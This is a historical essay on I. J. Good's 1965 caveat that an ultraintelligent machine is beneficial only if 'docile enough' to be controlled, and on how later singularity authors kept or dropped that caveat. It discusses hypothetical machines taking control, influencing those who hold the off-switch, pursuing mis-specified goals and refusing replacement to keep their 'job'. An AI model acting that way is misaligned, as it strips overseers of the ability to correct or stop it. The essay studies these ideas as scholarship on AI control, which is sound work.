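# How the controllability caveat dropped out of techno-optimist singularity writing

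## The condition in I. J. Good's sentence, and the background to it

Singularity writing consists of essays, books and talks about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Much of it goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this report, "Good's condition" refers to that proviso.

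Later authors fall roughly into two camps. Techno-optimists expect superintelligence (now the usual word for an intellect far beyond the best human minds) to be good on the whole, and welcome it. Control-focused authors treat control over such an intellect, or over its aims, as an unsolved problem that people should work on first. This split only partly matches who dropped Good's condition and who kept it. Some optimists discussed the danger at length, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which exists to work on the danger, quotes Good in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* but stops just before the condition.

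### What Good argued

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument supports less certainty than that. It gives a reason to expect a first round of improvement, but Good offered no argument at that point that later rounds would be as large or as quick.

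Good did answer two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody would bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. This reply preserves his argument for an intelligence explosion, but it also allows that the machine might have interests of its own, which is the reason to want a condition about docility.

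Good thought an ultraintelligent machine could do great good or great harm. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

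The condition is oddly worded. People need not know how to control the machine, because the machine is supposed to tell them, yet the word "keep" implies that they have it under control to begin with. So the machine must be docile at the start and then give sound advice on how to keep it so. The advice is only worth having if the initial docility is real, and Good did not explain how to get that. He expected people to teach the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, but he did not connect this teaching to docility.

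Good then called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". It is unclear whether "this point" means the explosion, the condition or both. Good was also the first to omit the condition, when he repeated in the paper's conclusions, some forty-five pages later, that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

The word "Singularity" has a separate origin. John Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. It caught on only after an essay by Vernor Vinge in 1993. Some later authors, as MIRI notes in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use it as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. But an intelligence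 explosion is a mechanism in which machines design better machines, whereas the Singularity in von Neumann's sense is a limit on what people can follow or foresee, which fast progress of some other kind could also bring about. Usage varies so much that the term can only be defined loosely, as a point at which superhuman intelligence or accelerating technology changes human affairs beyond ordinary forecasting.

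### Older warnings

The worry in Good's condition was about a century old by 1965. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known for the novel *Erewhon*, and the letter is now in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler applied Darwin's theory, published four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines descend from earlier machines, and that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he wrote, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

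Butler did not at first treat this as bad news. He wrote that the successors would be free of greed, jealousy and regret, and would look after people as people look after horses and dogs, because they would need human help to reproduce, to feed and to recover from breakdowns. But he then argued that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, that machine supremacy is only a matter of time, and that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" as a result. Any objection that destroying every machine is impossible would, he said, only prove that the servitude had begun. The letter is satirical, and its proposal is hardly a policy. Still, it contains something close to the later successor view (that machines replacing humans would be acceptable because they would be our descendants), as well as a call for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology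 because it is too dangerous.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the matter twice on the radio. In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that a thinking machine might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" He suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then the species would feel humbled. Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* Turing was bleaker in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which went out on a discussion programme called *The '51 Society*. He predicted that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred listeners to *Erewhon*.

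Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the fullest of the early arguments. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rests on a machine's speed and does not require the machine to be ultraintelligent. A machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism can then arrive too late to matter. Being able to stop the machine does not solve this, because people also need to know in time that they should. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the body sends back no reliable information about its position, so the patient falls over.

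Wiener gave the example of draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. A similar machine, trained on war games to fight a nuclear war, might win on points at the cost of national survival if the scoring rules did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". This is a stricter demand than docility, since the machine in the war game causes the bad outcome by following its scoring rules perfectly.

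Five years before Good published his sentence, Wiener also remarked that slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". If that holds for machines, Good was asking for two qualities that are in tension. This does not quite refute Good, who asked for a machine "docile enough" to give advice, which may be much less than complete subservience.

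The worry is much older than the techno-optimist books and essays of the 1980s and after. Hope is old too, if one counts Butler's serene machines. But a later author who left out the danger was omitting something that well-known scientists had described in public.

### Five treatments of the condition

An author who takes up Good's promise can do one of five things with the condition. The examples are invented.

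- Keep it as work to be done. "Nobody yet knows how to control such a machine, and we have to find out before we build one."
- Leave it out. "The first ultraintelligent machine will be the last thing we ever have to invent."
- Assume that it will be met. "The machine will help us, since we will have built it to help us."
- Argue that it cannot be met. "No cage of ours would hold a mind that far above our own."
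- Argue that it need not be met. "If our machines outgrow us, they are still our children, and we should wish them well."

Strictly speaking, an author drops the condition only by leaving it out. "This will be our last invention, provided that it is docile" does not imply "this will be our last invention", so an author who writes the shorter sentence claims more than Good did, and a reader who has not seen the original cannot tell. An author who argues that control is impossible or unnecessary at least raises the question, so readers can disagree. Authors who assume the machine will be docile are harder to classify, because some give reasons, which deserve consideration, while others just picture a docile machine.

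These positions can still have the same practical effect as omitting the condition. A reader who believes that control will come by itself, is impossible, or is unnecessary may see no reason to work on it before the machine arrives. The argument that control is impossible can also lead a reader to conclude, as Butler's letter does, that nobody should build the machine.

An author can also treat the condition differently in different places, as Good did within one paper. A summary that omits the condition is weak evidence of neglect if the same work stated it earlier, and a whole book that never mentions it is much stronger evidence.

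### The main authors

Good (1916–2009) worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and wrote repeatedly about ultraintelligent machines between 1959 and 1998. Hans Moravec (born 1948), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten our existence and that our culture has little choice but to build them. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularized the term "Singularity" with a 1993 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, in 2000, and described in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) how to design a machine whose goals would stay benevolent. Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), an inventor and the best-known optimist of the group, predicted the Singularity for 2045. Nick Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity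 Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### Gaps in the record

Most of the surviving evidence is published prose by prominent authors writing in English. It shows what they chose to print, which may differ from what they thought, and reveals little about how ordinary readers interpreted it.

The collections that historians of the subject rely on are also slanted. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) is a useful guide to the period before 1993, but he then ran the Singularity Institute and set out to list new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. One commenter complained that this left out everyone who doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked for sceptical texts from before 1993, and the commenter did not name one. That may mean that few exist, and perhaps also that people seldom write rebuttals to an idea that hardly anyone has heard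 of.

The worst gap is in the email record. Many of the arguments about superintelligence in the 1990s took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that favoured overcoming human limits through technology. The list began in 1991 and was at first private. Tim Freeman explained in *History/archive of list* (1996) that subscribers needed a writer's permission to forward a message, so publishing the archive would mean asking a very large number of people. He considered anything of value on the old list "essentially lost". Muehlhauser dated the start of the public record to 1998, but conceded that this was probably wrong after a reader pointed out that the archive has posts from 1996 and 1997. A second, shorter gap of about a year and a half separates the end of that archive from the start of its successor, according to a comment on *An interactive version of the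 extropians mailing list*. The private years include 1993, so most of what the Extropians wrote on the list when Vinge's essay came out cannot be checked.

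## I. J. Good's own writings, 1959 to 1998

Good's writings survive much better than the Extropians' emails. He wrote about 800 papers, according to the statistician David Banks, who interviewed him for *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), and he returned to machines more intelligent than people in several of them. In these papers he both wants to build such a machine soon and worries about controlling it. He proposed quite different ways of controlling it at different times.

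In a 1951 book review, excerpted on a page of quotations titled *superintelligence*, Good wrote that a machine would probably cross the line between man's intellectual inferior and his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". This is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the sentence doesn't mention control.

### The IBM lecture

Good first discussed the explosion and the danger together in a lecture at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed it in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. Good was lukewarm about it. He listed the choice of a good name as Rosenblatt's first contribution, and remarked that Rosenblatt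 seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

Near the end, Good discussed how much money should be spent on artificial brains, which depended on the chance of success. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful one within the next hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988.

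On the last page, Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he said. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a "Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He gave his remedy in one sentence: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

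This differs from the condition he wrote a few years later. In the lecture, Good has people settle the machines' aim, presumably before the explosion, and does not suggest asking a machine for advice. His remedy is closer to Wiener's demand, published the next year, that people be sure of a machine's purpose before they lose the ability to step in. Good mentions something Wiener told him about the history of neuron models, so the two had been in touch, but nothing in the lecture suggests that either took this idea from the other.

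Good did not say how to give a machine an aim. He came closest in his account of the perceptron, where the experimenter strengthens the connections that lead to responses he considers satisfactory. Good also defined learning as using experience to improve a procedure for pursuing an aim, and under this definition the aim itself stays the same. That would be reassuring if the explosion consisted of one machine learning, but Good described machines that design other machines, and each new machine would have to get its aim from the previous one. He did not discuss whether the aim of serving people would be passed on.

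### Lengthening the transition

The lecture closes with a second proposal, which later writers have quoted less than the remark about Utopia and extermination. It concerns the choice between two kinds of research. One, which included the perceptron, tried to imitate the brain. The other tried to work out what people do when they act intelligently and then program an ordinary computer to do the same, as researchers had begun to do for draughts, chess, and proofs in logic and geometry.

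Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If he was right, people would have no very good machines for a long time and then, very soon afterwards, a great many exceedingly good ones, with hardly any time to get used to them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that von Neumann had used the same term in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He said that automata below a critical size can only produce simpler automata, while above it the process can become "explosive".

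Good concluded that work on ordinary computers was especially important because it would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt. He did not explain why it would do this. The reason is probably that programs are useful well before they match a brain, for example when they can play fair chess or prove easy theorems. They would therefore improve in public view over years, and society could adjust to each stage. Good wanted more of this research so that the change would be less sudden, but he was not asking anyone to slow down.

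There is a difficulty with this in the same page or so of the lecture. Good expected efficient intelligent machines to eventually combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would do the rest. If so, progress with programs would also supply one of the final machine's two parts and could bring the explosion closer. The transition would be longer overall only if useful programs were brought forward by more than the explosion was. Good gave no estimate of either.

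Still, unlike Good's 1965 condition, this is a concrete suggestion about what researchers should do before the machine exists and does not depend on the machine's cooperation.

### The chapter of 1962

In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates: An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*. Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) shows that he wrote much of it himself, including pieces on precognition and remote-control dentistry. His seven-page chapter, "The social implications of artificial intelligence", therefore appeared in a book where readers would not expect a research programme.

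The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, quotes Good's statement in the chapter that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". The problems Good named were overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient low-grade robots.

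These are side effects of machines that do what people want. Nobody in the passage loses control of anything, so it is milder than the 1958 lecture. But as in the later condition, the machine causes a problem and people look to it for the solution. That seems reasonable for unemployment, since a machine that has put people out of work may still give honest advice about wages or taxes. It is much less clear that people can ask a machine for help when the problem is that it is unwilling to help.

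### The 1965 argument, premise by premise

The 1965 paper grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Virginia Tech's list describes it as a much expanded version of a conference paper on the relevance of semantics to building an artificial intelligence economically. That origin partly explains why so little of the paper is about control. Most of it is about brains, memory and meaning, and the famous passage comes in a short section on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth.

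Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow.
5. So people need never make another invention, provided that Good's condition holds.

The first premise is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. Strictly, though, they only show that the machine could design better machines than people can, whereas Good needs it to design machines better than itself. Adding that people will have built the first ultraintelligent machine can fill the gap, because a much better designer with similar resources should be able to improve on their work. This is plausible if better machines are physically possible and the next improvement is not much harder to find than the last. For an explosion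 to occur, the second assumption must hold at every round.

Control only comes in at step 5. If the earlier steps lead to an explosion, they do so whether the machine is docile or hostile. The claim that people "need" make no further inventions does depend on docility, because people can stop inventing things only if the machines invent what people want and let them have it. Without the condition, the argument might still show that the machine is the last invention people *will* make, but the reason could be that humans had gone extinct.

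So Good's argument that the machine would be beneficial has controllability as a premise. When he left that condition out of his conclusions, his stated reason was that the machine "will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'", which does not by itself show that it would be beneficial. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes the versions with and without the condition consecutively.

### Is the condition circular?

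On a first reading, Good's caveat is circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from its own advice, which they can trust only if they already control it.

Good's condition is not circular if "docile enough" means something weaker than lasting control. Suppose the first machine answers questions honestly for a while, though nobody can be sure it will still do so after it has improved itself. People could use that time to ask how to make the arrangement permanent. They would then be using limited, temporary control to gain greater and more lasting control.

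But people would need to recognise this initial honesty. A machine trying to escape control could also offer advice on how to control it, and that advice might look just as good. People who needed the advice would be in a poor position to tell the difference. It would help a lot if they could check advice they could not have come up with themselves, as a mathematician can often follow a proof that somebody else had to find. Good did not say whether advice about control could be checked this way, and it seems to me that his whole condition depends on it.

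The word "docile" once meant "teachable", and this older sense suits the paper, in which the machine starts as a pupil. Good wanted it to be fluent in ordinary language so that an instructor could teach it quickly and "later the machine will be able to teach the instructor rapidly". Asking the machine how to control it would be an odd case of this reversal, because the instructor would be asking a former pupil how to stay in charge.

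Another problem is that the condition covers only the first machine. Good wrote in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Those later machines would make most of the inventions that people no longer needed to make. Advice on controlling the first machine might not apply to them unless it passed on its docility. The 1958 lecture has the same gap, except that it concerns the aim of serving people rather than docility.

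### Why Good was in a hurry

Good hardly defended the paper's opening sentence, which was about human survival. Apart from the remark about surviving indefinitely, he suggested only that machines might solve the social problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those the machines themselves caused.

Barrat places the paper against a background of Cold War crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. The missile crisis fits the dates better. Good gave one of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of that crisis, and finished his first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died. Good later described the opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War", so the Cold War has better support as a motive than any other, although he was looking back over more than thirty years.

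Barrat also suggests that Good's war work made him hopeful about machines, though he presents the connection as his own and quotes nothing in which Good makes it. Good told Banks that his father had left Poland, then under the tsar, because he did not see why he should fight for a country where pogroms were going on. During the Second World War, Good was the main statistician in codebreaking teams at Bletchley Park, which used early computers against German ciphers. A man with this history might well think that a cleverer machine could save people again.

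Neural networks had a more direct influence. Barrat quotes Good as saying that he thought them as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Barrat writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, and that the idea of the intelligence explosion came two years later. Good's printed lecture shows that both dates are too late, because he was already describing an explosion in December 1958. In that lecture he warned of extermination but did not say that human survival depended on the machine. So the worry about control came before the claim about survival, at least in print.

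Good may also have opened with the survival of the species partly to get people to consider spending a large sum. He estimated in 1965 that simulating every neuron of a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a small fraction of that. This does not mean he was insincere, and he wrote that his remarks seemed to him "very real and urgent".

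Haste and control can conflict, since taking time to make a machine docile delays its arrival. Good did not discuss how long a delay docility would be worth. His attitude to the period before the explosion had also shifted. In 1958 he valued it because it would let people adapt. In 1965 he expected people and computers working closely together to achieve impressive things by about 1980, and he concluded that their success would encourage "large grants for further development".

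### Safeguards and a deadline, 1970

Good gave the dangers more attention in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

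*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Good's argument that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too soon to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, and gave this hope as his main reason for raising the matter. This expected-value argument does not depend on the confident forecasts of his earlier papers.

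The proposal also fills a gap in the 1965 condition, because people would discuss safeguards by 1980 and work them out for themselves, before there was a machine to ask. Nobody seems to have started such an association for at least two decades.

Good also rejected relying on switching off the power, because a sufficiently clever machine could influence the people responsible for the switch. He concluded that people should watch a machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. This went further than Turing's brief mention of the switch and returned to Good's 1958 position, when he wanted machines to have the right aim. But he added "if possible", which suggests he was not sure people could tell what a machine's motives were.

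Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. That complaint is fairer to the 1965 paper than to the 1970 one, in which Good considered what the world would be like if machines took over and people died out. If machines could not be conscious, he wrote, there would be only "a zombie world", which might be complex and interesting but would have nobody in it to be interested. He put its value at zero, which he thought preferable to the negative value of many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

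That comparison is much weaker than the successor view, though it may sound similar. Good ranked an empty world above a miserable one, but not above a world in which people live well, and he did not welcome the machines as descendants. The passage does show that he was willing to consider human extinction a possible result and to ask how bad it would be, at a time when he was also promoting the machine's benefits.

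### Teaching a machine ethics, 1982

In 1982 Good took up the question of what a well-motivated machine would need to know. He imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical, along with examples of discussions about ethics. The machine would work out one or more general theories from these examples, in enough detail to deduce their consequences in most realistic situations.

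This is the most specific proposal he made about a machine's values. It avoids having to write down a complete moral theory, which nobody has managed to do, but it has at least two weaknesses. The examples record what people call ethical, so the machine could also learn their mistakes and prejudices, although the discussions might help it notice some of these. And a machine that can state an ethical theory accurately won't necessarily act on it. The proposal deals with the machine's knowledge of ethics, while the 1970 paper was about its motivation.

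Good wrote that philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, but that people might not have to solve them before designing an ethical machine. An alternative that "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them.

This is the circularity of 1965 in a slightly different form. People would build the machine before they knew how to make it ethical, and then ask it what being ethical consists of. Its answer might be correct, and people might even be able to follow the reasoning. But until it answered, there would be an ultraintelligent machine whose ethics nobody had settled, and the danger Good described in 1970 would arise during that period. His phrasing is cautious, and he may have meant only that it was an open question whether to build the machine or work out its ethics first.

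### The note of 1998

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person and submitted it, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years. Pendleton, who remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, found a copy of the biography among his papers.

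In the note, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over" because of international competition, and added that "we are lemmings".

Barrat's account is the only source for the note, and he is not always reliable on details. For example, he puts Good's birth in 1915, while Banks gives 9 December 1916, and his dates for the perceptron work are wrong. But he quotes the note at some length, and its playful manner is like that of Good's other writing, so there is no particular reason to doubt it.

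Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, and he calls the note a U-turn. This is true of the sentence about survival but less true of Good's views as a whole, since he had spoken of extermination in 1958, was unsure in 1965 whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and asked for an association to deal with the dangers in 1970. His view of what people could do changed more. His earlier proposals all assumed that somebody could still affect the outcome, whether by choosing the machines' aim, discussing safeguards or picking the right examples, but by 1998 he had given up that assumption.

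His reason was political. He said that countries were competing, so nobody could risk waiting for safeguards, even if they existed in principle. He did not say that a superior mind would defeat every safeguard, though that would have been a natural extension of his remarks about the power switch. In 1970 he had been more hopeful about countries as well, and had proposed "press-button peace" based on computerized international cooperation.

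Almost nobody knew about the note, so it had no influence on the debates of the following years. Virginia Tech reissued Good's 1965 paper as a technical report in March 2005, when he was 88. The abstract still opened with the original sentence about survival.

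## How later authors quoted Good's sentence

Almost nobody saw Good's 1998 note, but many later authors quoted his 1965 paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine. Barrat wrote in 2013 that two ideas from the paper "almost always get left out" when people quote that paragraph. One is the paper's opening sentence, about human survival, and the other is Good's condition, which Barrat called "frequently omitted". Barrat didn't name anyone who had left them out, so his claim has to be checked against the quotations.

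Barrat's chapter shows how much the sixteen-word condition changes the impression of Good. Barrat first quoted the paragraph only as far as "the last invention that man need ever make", ending with an ellipsis, and summed up Good's idea as an "inescapable and beneficial milestone". A few lines later he restored the condition and described Good as "acutely aware" that such machines "could blow up in our faces".

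### Ellipsis or full stop

Good's sentence has a comma after "need ever make". An author who ends the quotation there can mark the cut with an ellipsis, as Barrat did at first, or replace the comma with a full stop. Unlike an ellipsis, a full stop gives readers no sign that words are missing, so they have no reason to look them up.

Some publishers let a quotation end with a full stop where the original sentence continues, as long as the meaning stays the same, so a full stop does not prove bad faith. But cutting the caveat changes the meaning, and an author who wanted an unconditional version could have quoted the one in Good's conclusions.

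### Who cut the condition

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) quotes Good's paragraph as an epigraph in its first chapter, but ends the quotation with a full stop in place of the caveat about control. Kurzweil's own summary of Good on the next page, about machines "designing their next generation without human intervention", does not mention control either.

Kurzweil had very likely seen Good's whole sentence. The epigraph directly above Good's comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good with the condition. *What is the Singularity?*, on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, is a copy of that essay with the condition intact. Still, it would be hard to accuse Kurzweil of hiding the danger. The lines he chose from Vinge end with a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and a later chapter has a section on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI. Shortly before the epigraphs, he warned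 that the Singularity would also "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations", but that warning is about people misusing technology, whereas Good was worried about the machine itself.

MIRI and its founder, Yudkowsky, also cut the condition, so optimists were not the only ones to do so. Yudkowsky (2013) opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, putting a full stop in place of the condition. His subject was whether a machine that uses its intelligence to improve itself would get large enough returns for an intelligence explosion. In a footnote he added that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad "would depend strictly on the AI's goal system".

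MIRI said even more about control in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. It wrote that a superintelligence could solve humanity's problems "if programmed with the right motivations", and argued that neither keeping it off the internet nor building constraints into it was likely to work for long. Like Good, MIRI made the benefit conditional, but it used its own words and referred to the machine's motivations rather than its docility. Someone who reads the whole FAQ will learn about the danger, but not that Good had pointed it out in 1965.

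In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers also cut Good's condition about control and ended the quotation with a full stop. Three pages later he listed "an end to the human race" among the dangers, and he devoted part of the paper to improving the chances of a good outcome. He also restated Good's argument as two premises and a conclusion, none of which involves control: there will be AI more intelligent than any human; if there is, there will be AI far more intelligent still; so there will be superintelligence.

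Chalmers, Yudkowsky and MIRI all quoted Good to introduce the intelligence explosion, which does not depend on the machine being docile. This suggests a reasonable defence of cutting the docility condition. But Good's argument for the explosion ends a sentence earlier, where human intelligence is "left far behind", so they had no obvious use for the line about the last invention either. Perhaps they kept it just because it is the most memorable line in the paragraph.

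### Copied quotations

Some authors may have left out the condition without deciding to, because they copied a quotation that was already shortened. Awret's *Introduction* to a 2012 journal issue about Chalmers's paper quotes the same shortened paragraph, and its next sentence, about Vinge and the term "singularity", also appears word for word in Chalmers's paper. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post that credits Chalmers with refining Good's argument, has the same cut. *Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined* (2025), on the book-summary website Unearned Wisdom, reproduces Kurzweil's epigraph, including the attribution line in capitals.

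Time (2011) printed the short version in a long feature on Kurzweil, and may well have taken it from his book, which the feature described as a best seller. Like Kurzweil, Time acknowledged the danger, raising the possibility a few paragraphs before the quotation that computers would "turn on humanity and annihilate us".

Reference sites have also spread Good's sentence without its controllability condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes it this way, as does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, which starts with his sentence about human survival. Barrat complained that authors leave out both that sentence and the condition. Keeping the survival sentence but dropping the condition makes Good look more enthusiastic than he was.

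Because some authors copied the shortened quotation from Kurzweil or Chalmers, the number of shortened quotations overstates how many authors chose to drop the condition. Kurzweil's is the earliest shortened quotation among these texts, but someone may have made the same cut before him.

### Who kept it

Vinge kept Good's condition in *Technological Singularity*, but did not expect anyone to meet it. Right after the quotation, he wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool" any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Yet in the same essay he referred to "my technological optimism", so an author could think of himself as an optimist and still quote Good in full.

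Bostrom called Good's paragraph "oft-quoted" in *Superintelligence* (2014) and included the condition about control, as the excerpt on the e-book service Bookmate shows. Burden and colleagues also quoted the paragraph in full in their history of AI safety work, and commented that its last sentence "hints at the possible risks".

Authors with quite different concerns also kept the condition. The AI researcher François Chollet doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen at all, but he quoted the condition in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted. The undated essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* takes nearly the opposite view and also includes the condition, marking a small omission elsewhere in the paragraph with an ellipsis.

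### Paraphrases of Good

The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz reworked Good's opening sentence in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), long before any of these quotations. Good had claimed that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Lukasiewicz wrote only that survival "may depend" on this, "or the ultraintelligent machine may take over" and make the human race redundant, or develop another form of life.

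Lukasiewicz did not repeat the condition, but he stated the danger more plainly than Good had in that opening sentence. He presented survival and takeover as alternatives without saying what would decide between them, whereas Good had named a condition, the machine's docility, that people might try to bring about. Lukasiewicz added that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict the effects of such a machine, though he found the temptation to speculate "irresistible".

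A later paraphrase changed Good's meaning in another way. Afflictor's *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make* reposts part of a University of Cambridge article about AI and the human future. The article attributes to Good the idea of the last invention "that mankind will ever make", without his condition. Replacing Good's "need" with "will" removes the promise of a benefit. The article also wrongly says that Good wrote his paper for *New Scientist*, which suggests that the writer was working from a secondary source.

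### The texts compared

The twelve texts in the table are a hand-picked sample, so the totals don't reliably show how common each treatment is.

| Text | Year | Outlook | Treatment of Good's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukasiewicz | 1974 | Sees survival or takeover as possible | Paraphrases Good's opening; no condition, but mentions takeover |
| Vinge | 1993 | Expects the Singularity and fears it may go badly | Keeps it |
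| Kurzweil | 2005 | Techno-optimist | Cuts it, full stop |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Weighs benefits and dangers | Cuts it, full stop |
| Time | 2011 | Magazine feature on Kurzweil | Cuts it, full stop |
| MIRI | 2011 or later | Control-focused | Cuts it, full stop |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | Control-focused | Cuts it, full stop |
| Barrat | 2013 | Control-focused | Cuts it with an ellipsis, then restores it |
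| Bostrom | 2014 | Control-focused | Keeps it |
| Chollet | 2017 | Doubts that an explosion will happen | Keeps it |
| Burden and colleagues | 2023 | Control-focused | Keeps it |
| Unearned Wisdom | 2025 | Summary of Kurzweil's book | Cuts it, full stop |

Barrat's complaint was fair when he made it. Of the earlier authors in the table who quoted the paragraph, only Vinge kept the condition. Most of the later ones kept it, and the one exception copied Kurzweil. Barrat's complaint may have influenced later authors, or they may have copied the paragraph from Bostrom, but the sample is too small to show that habits changed.

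The table shows that cutting the condition is not a reliable sign of an author's outlook. Control-focused authors both kept and cut it, and MIRI and Yudkowsky cut it in texts where they also say that the outcome depends on the machine's motivations or goals. The table cannot show whether optimists cut it more often than others, because its only clear techno-optimist is Kurzweil, apart from a website summarizing his book, and it includes no Extropians. Finding out who stopped treating control as a condition of the benefit requires looking at what authors argued and what their institutions worked on.

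## Minsky, Drexler and Moravec in the 1980s

Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and Hans Moravec all expected machines to surpass people, and in the 1980s all three wrote about what could go wrong. They disagreed about what to do. Minsky warned that people would struggle even to say what they wanted from such machines. Drexler proposed safeguards, while Moravec thought people should build the machines anyway and eventually make way for them.

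### Minsky on delegating wishes

Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, had raised the question of control before. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes him as calling it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

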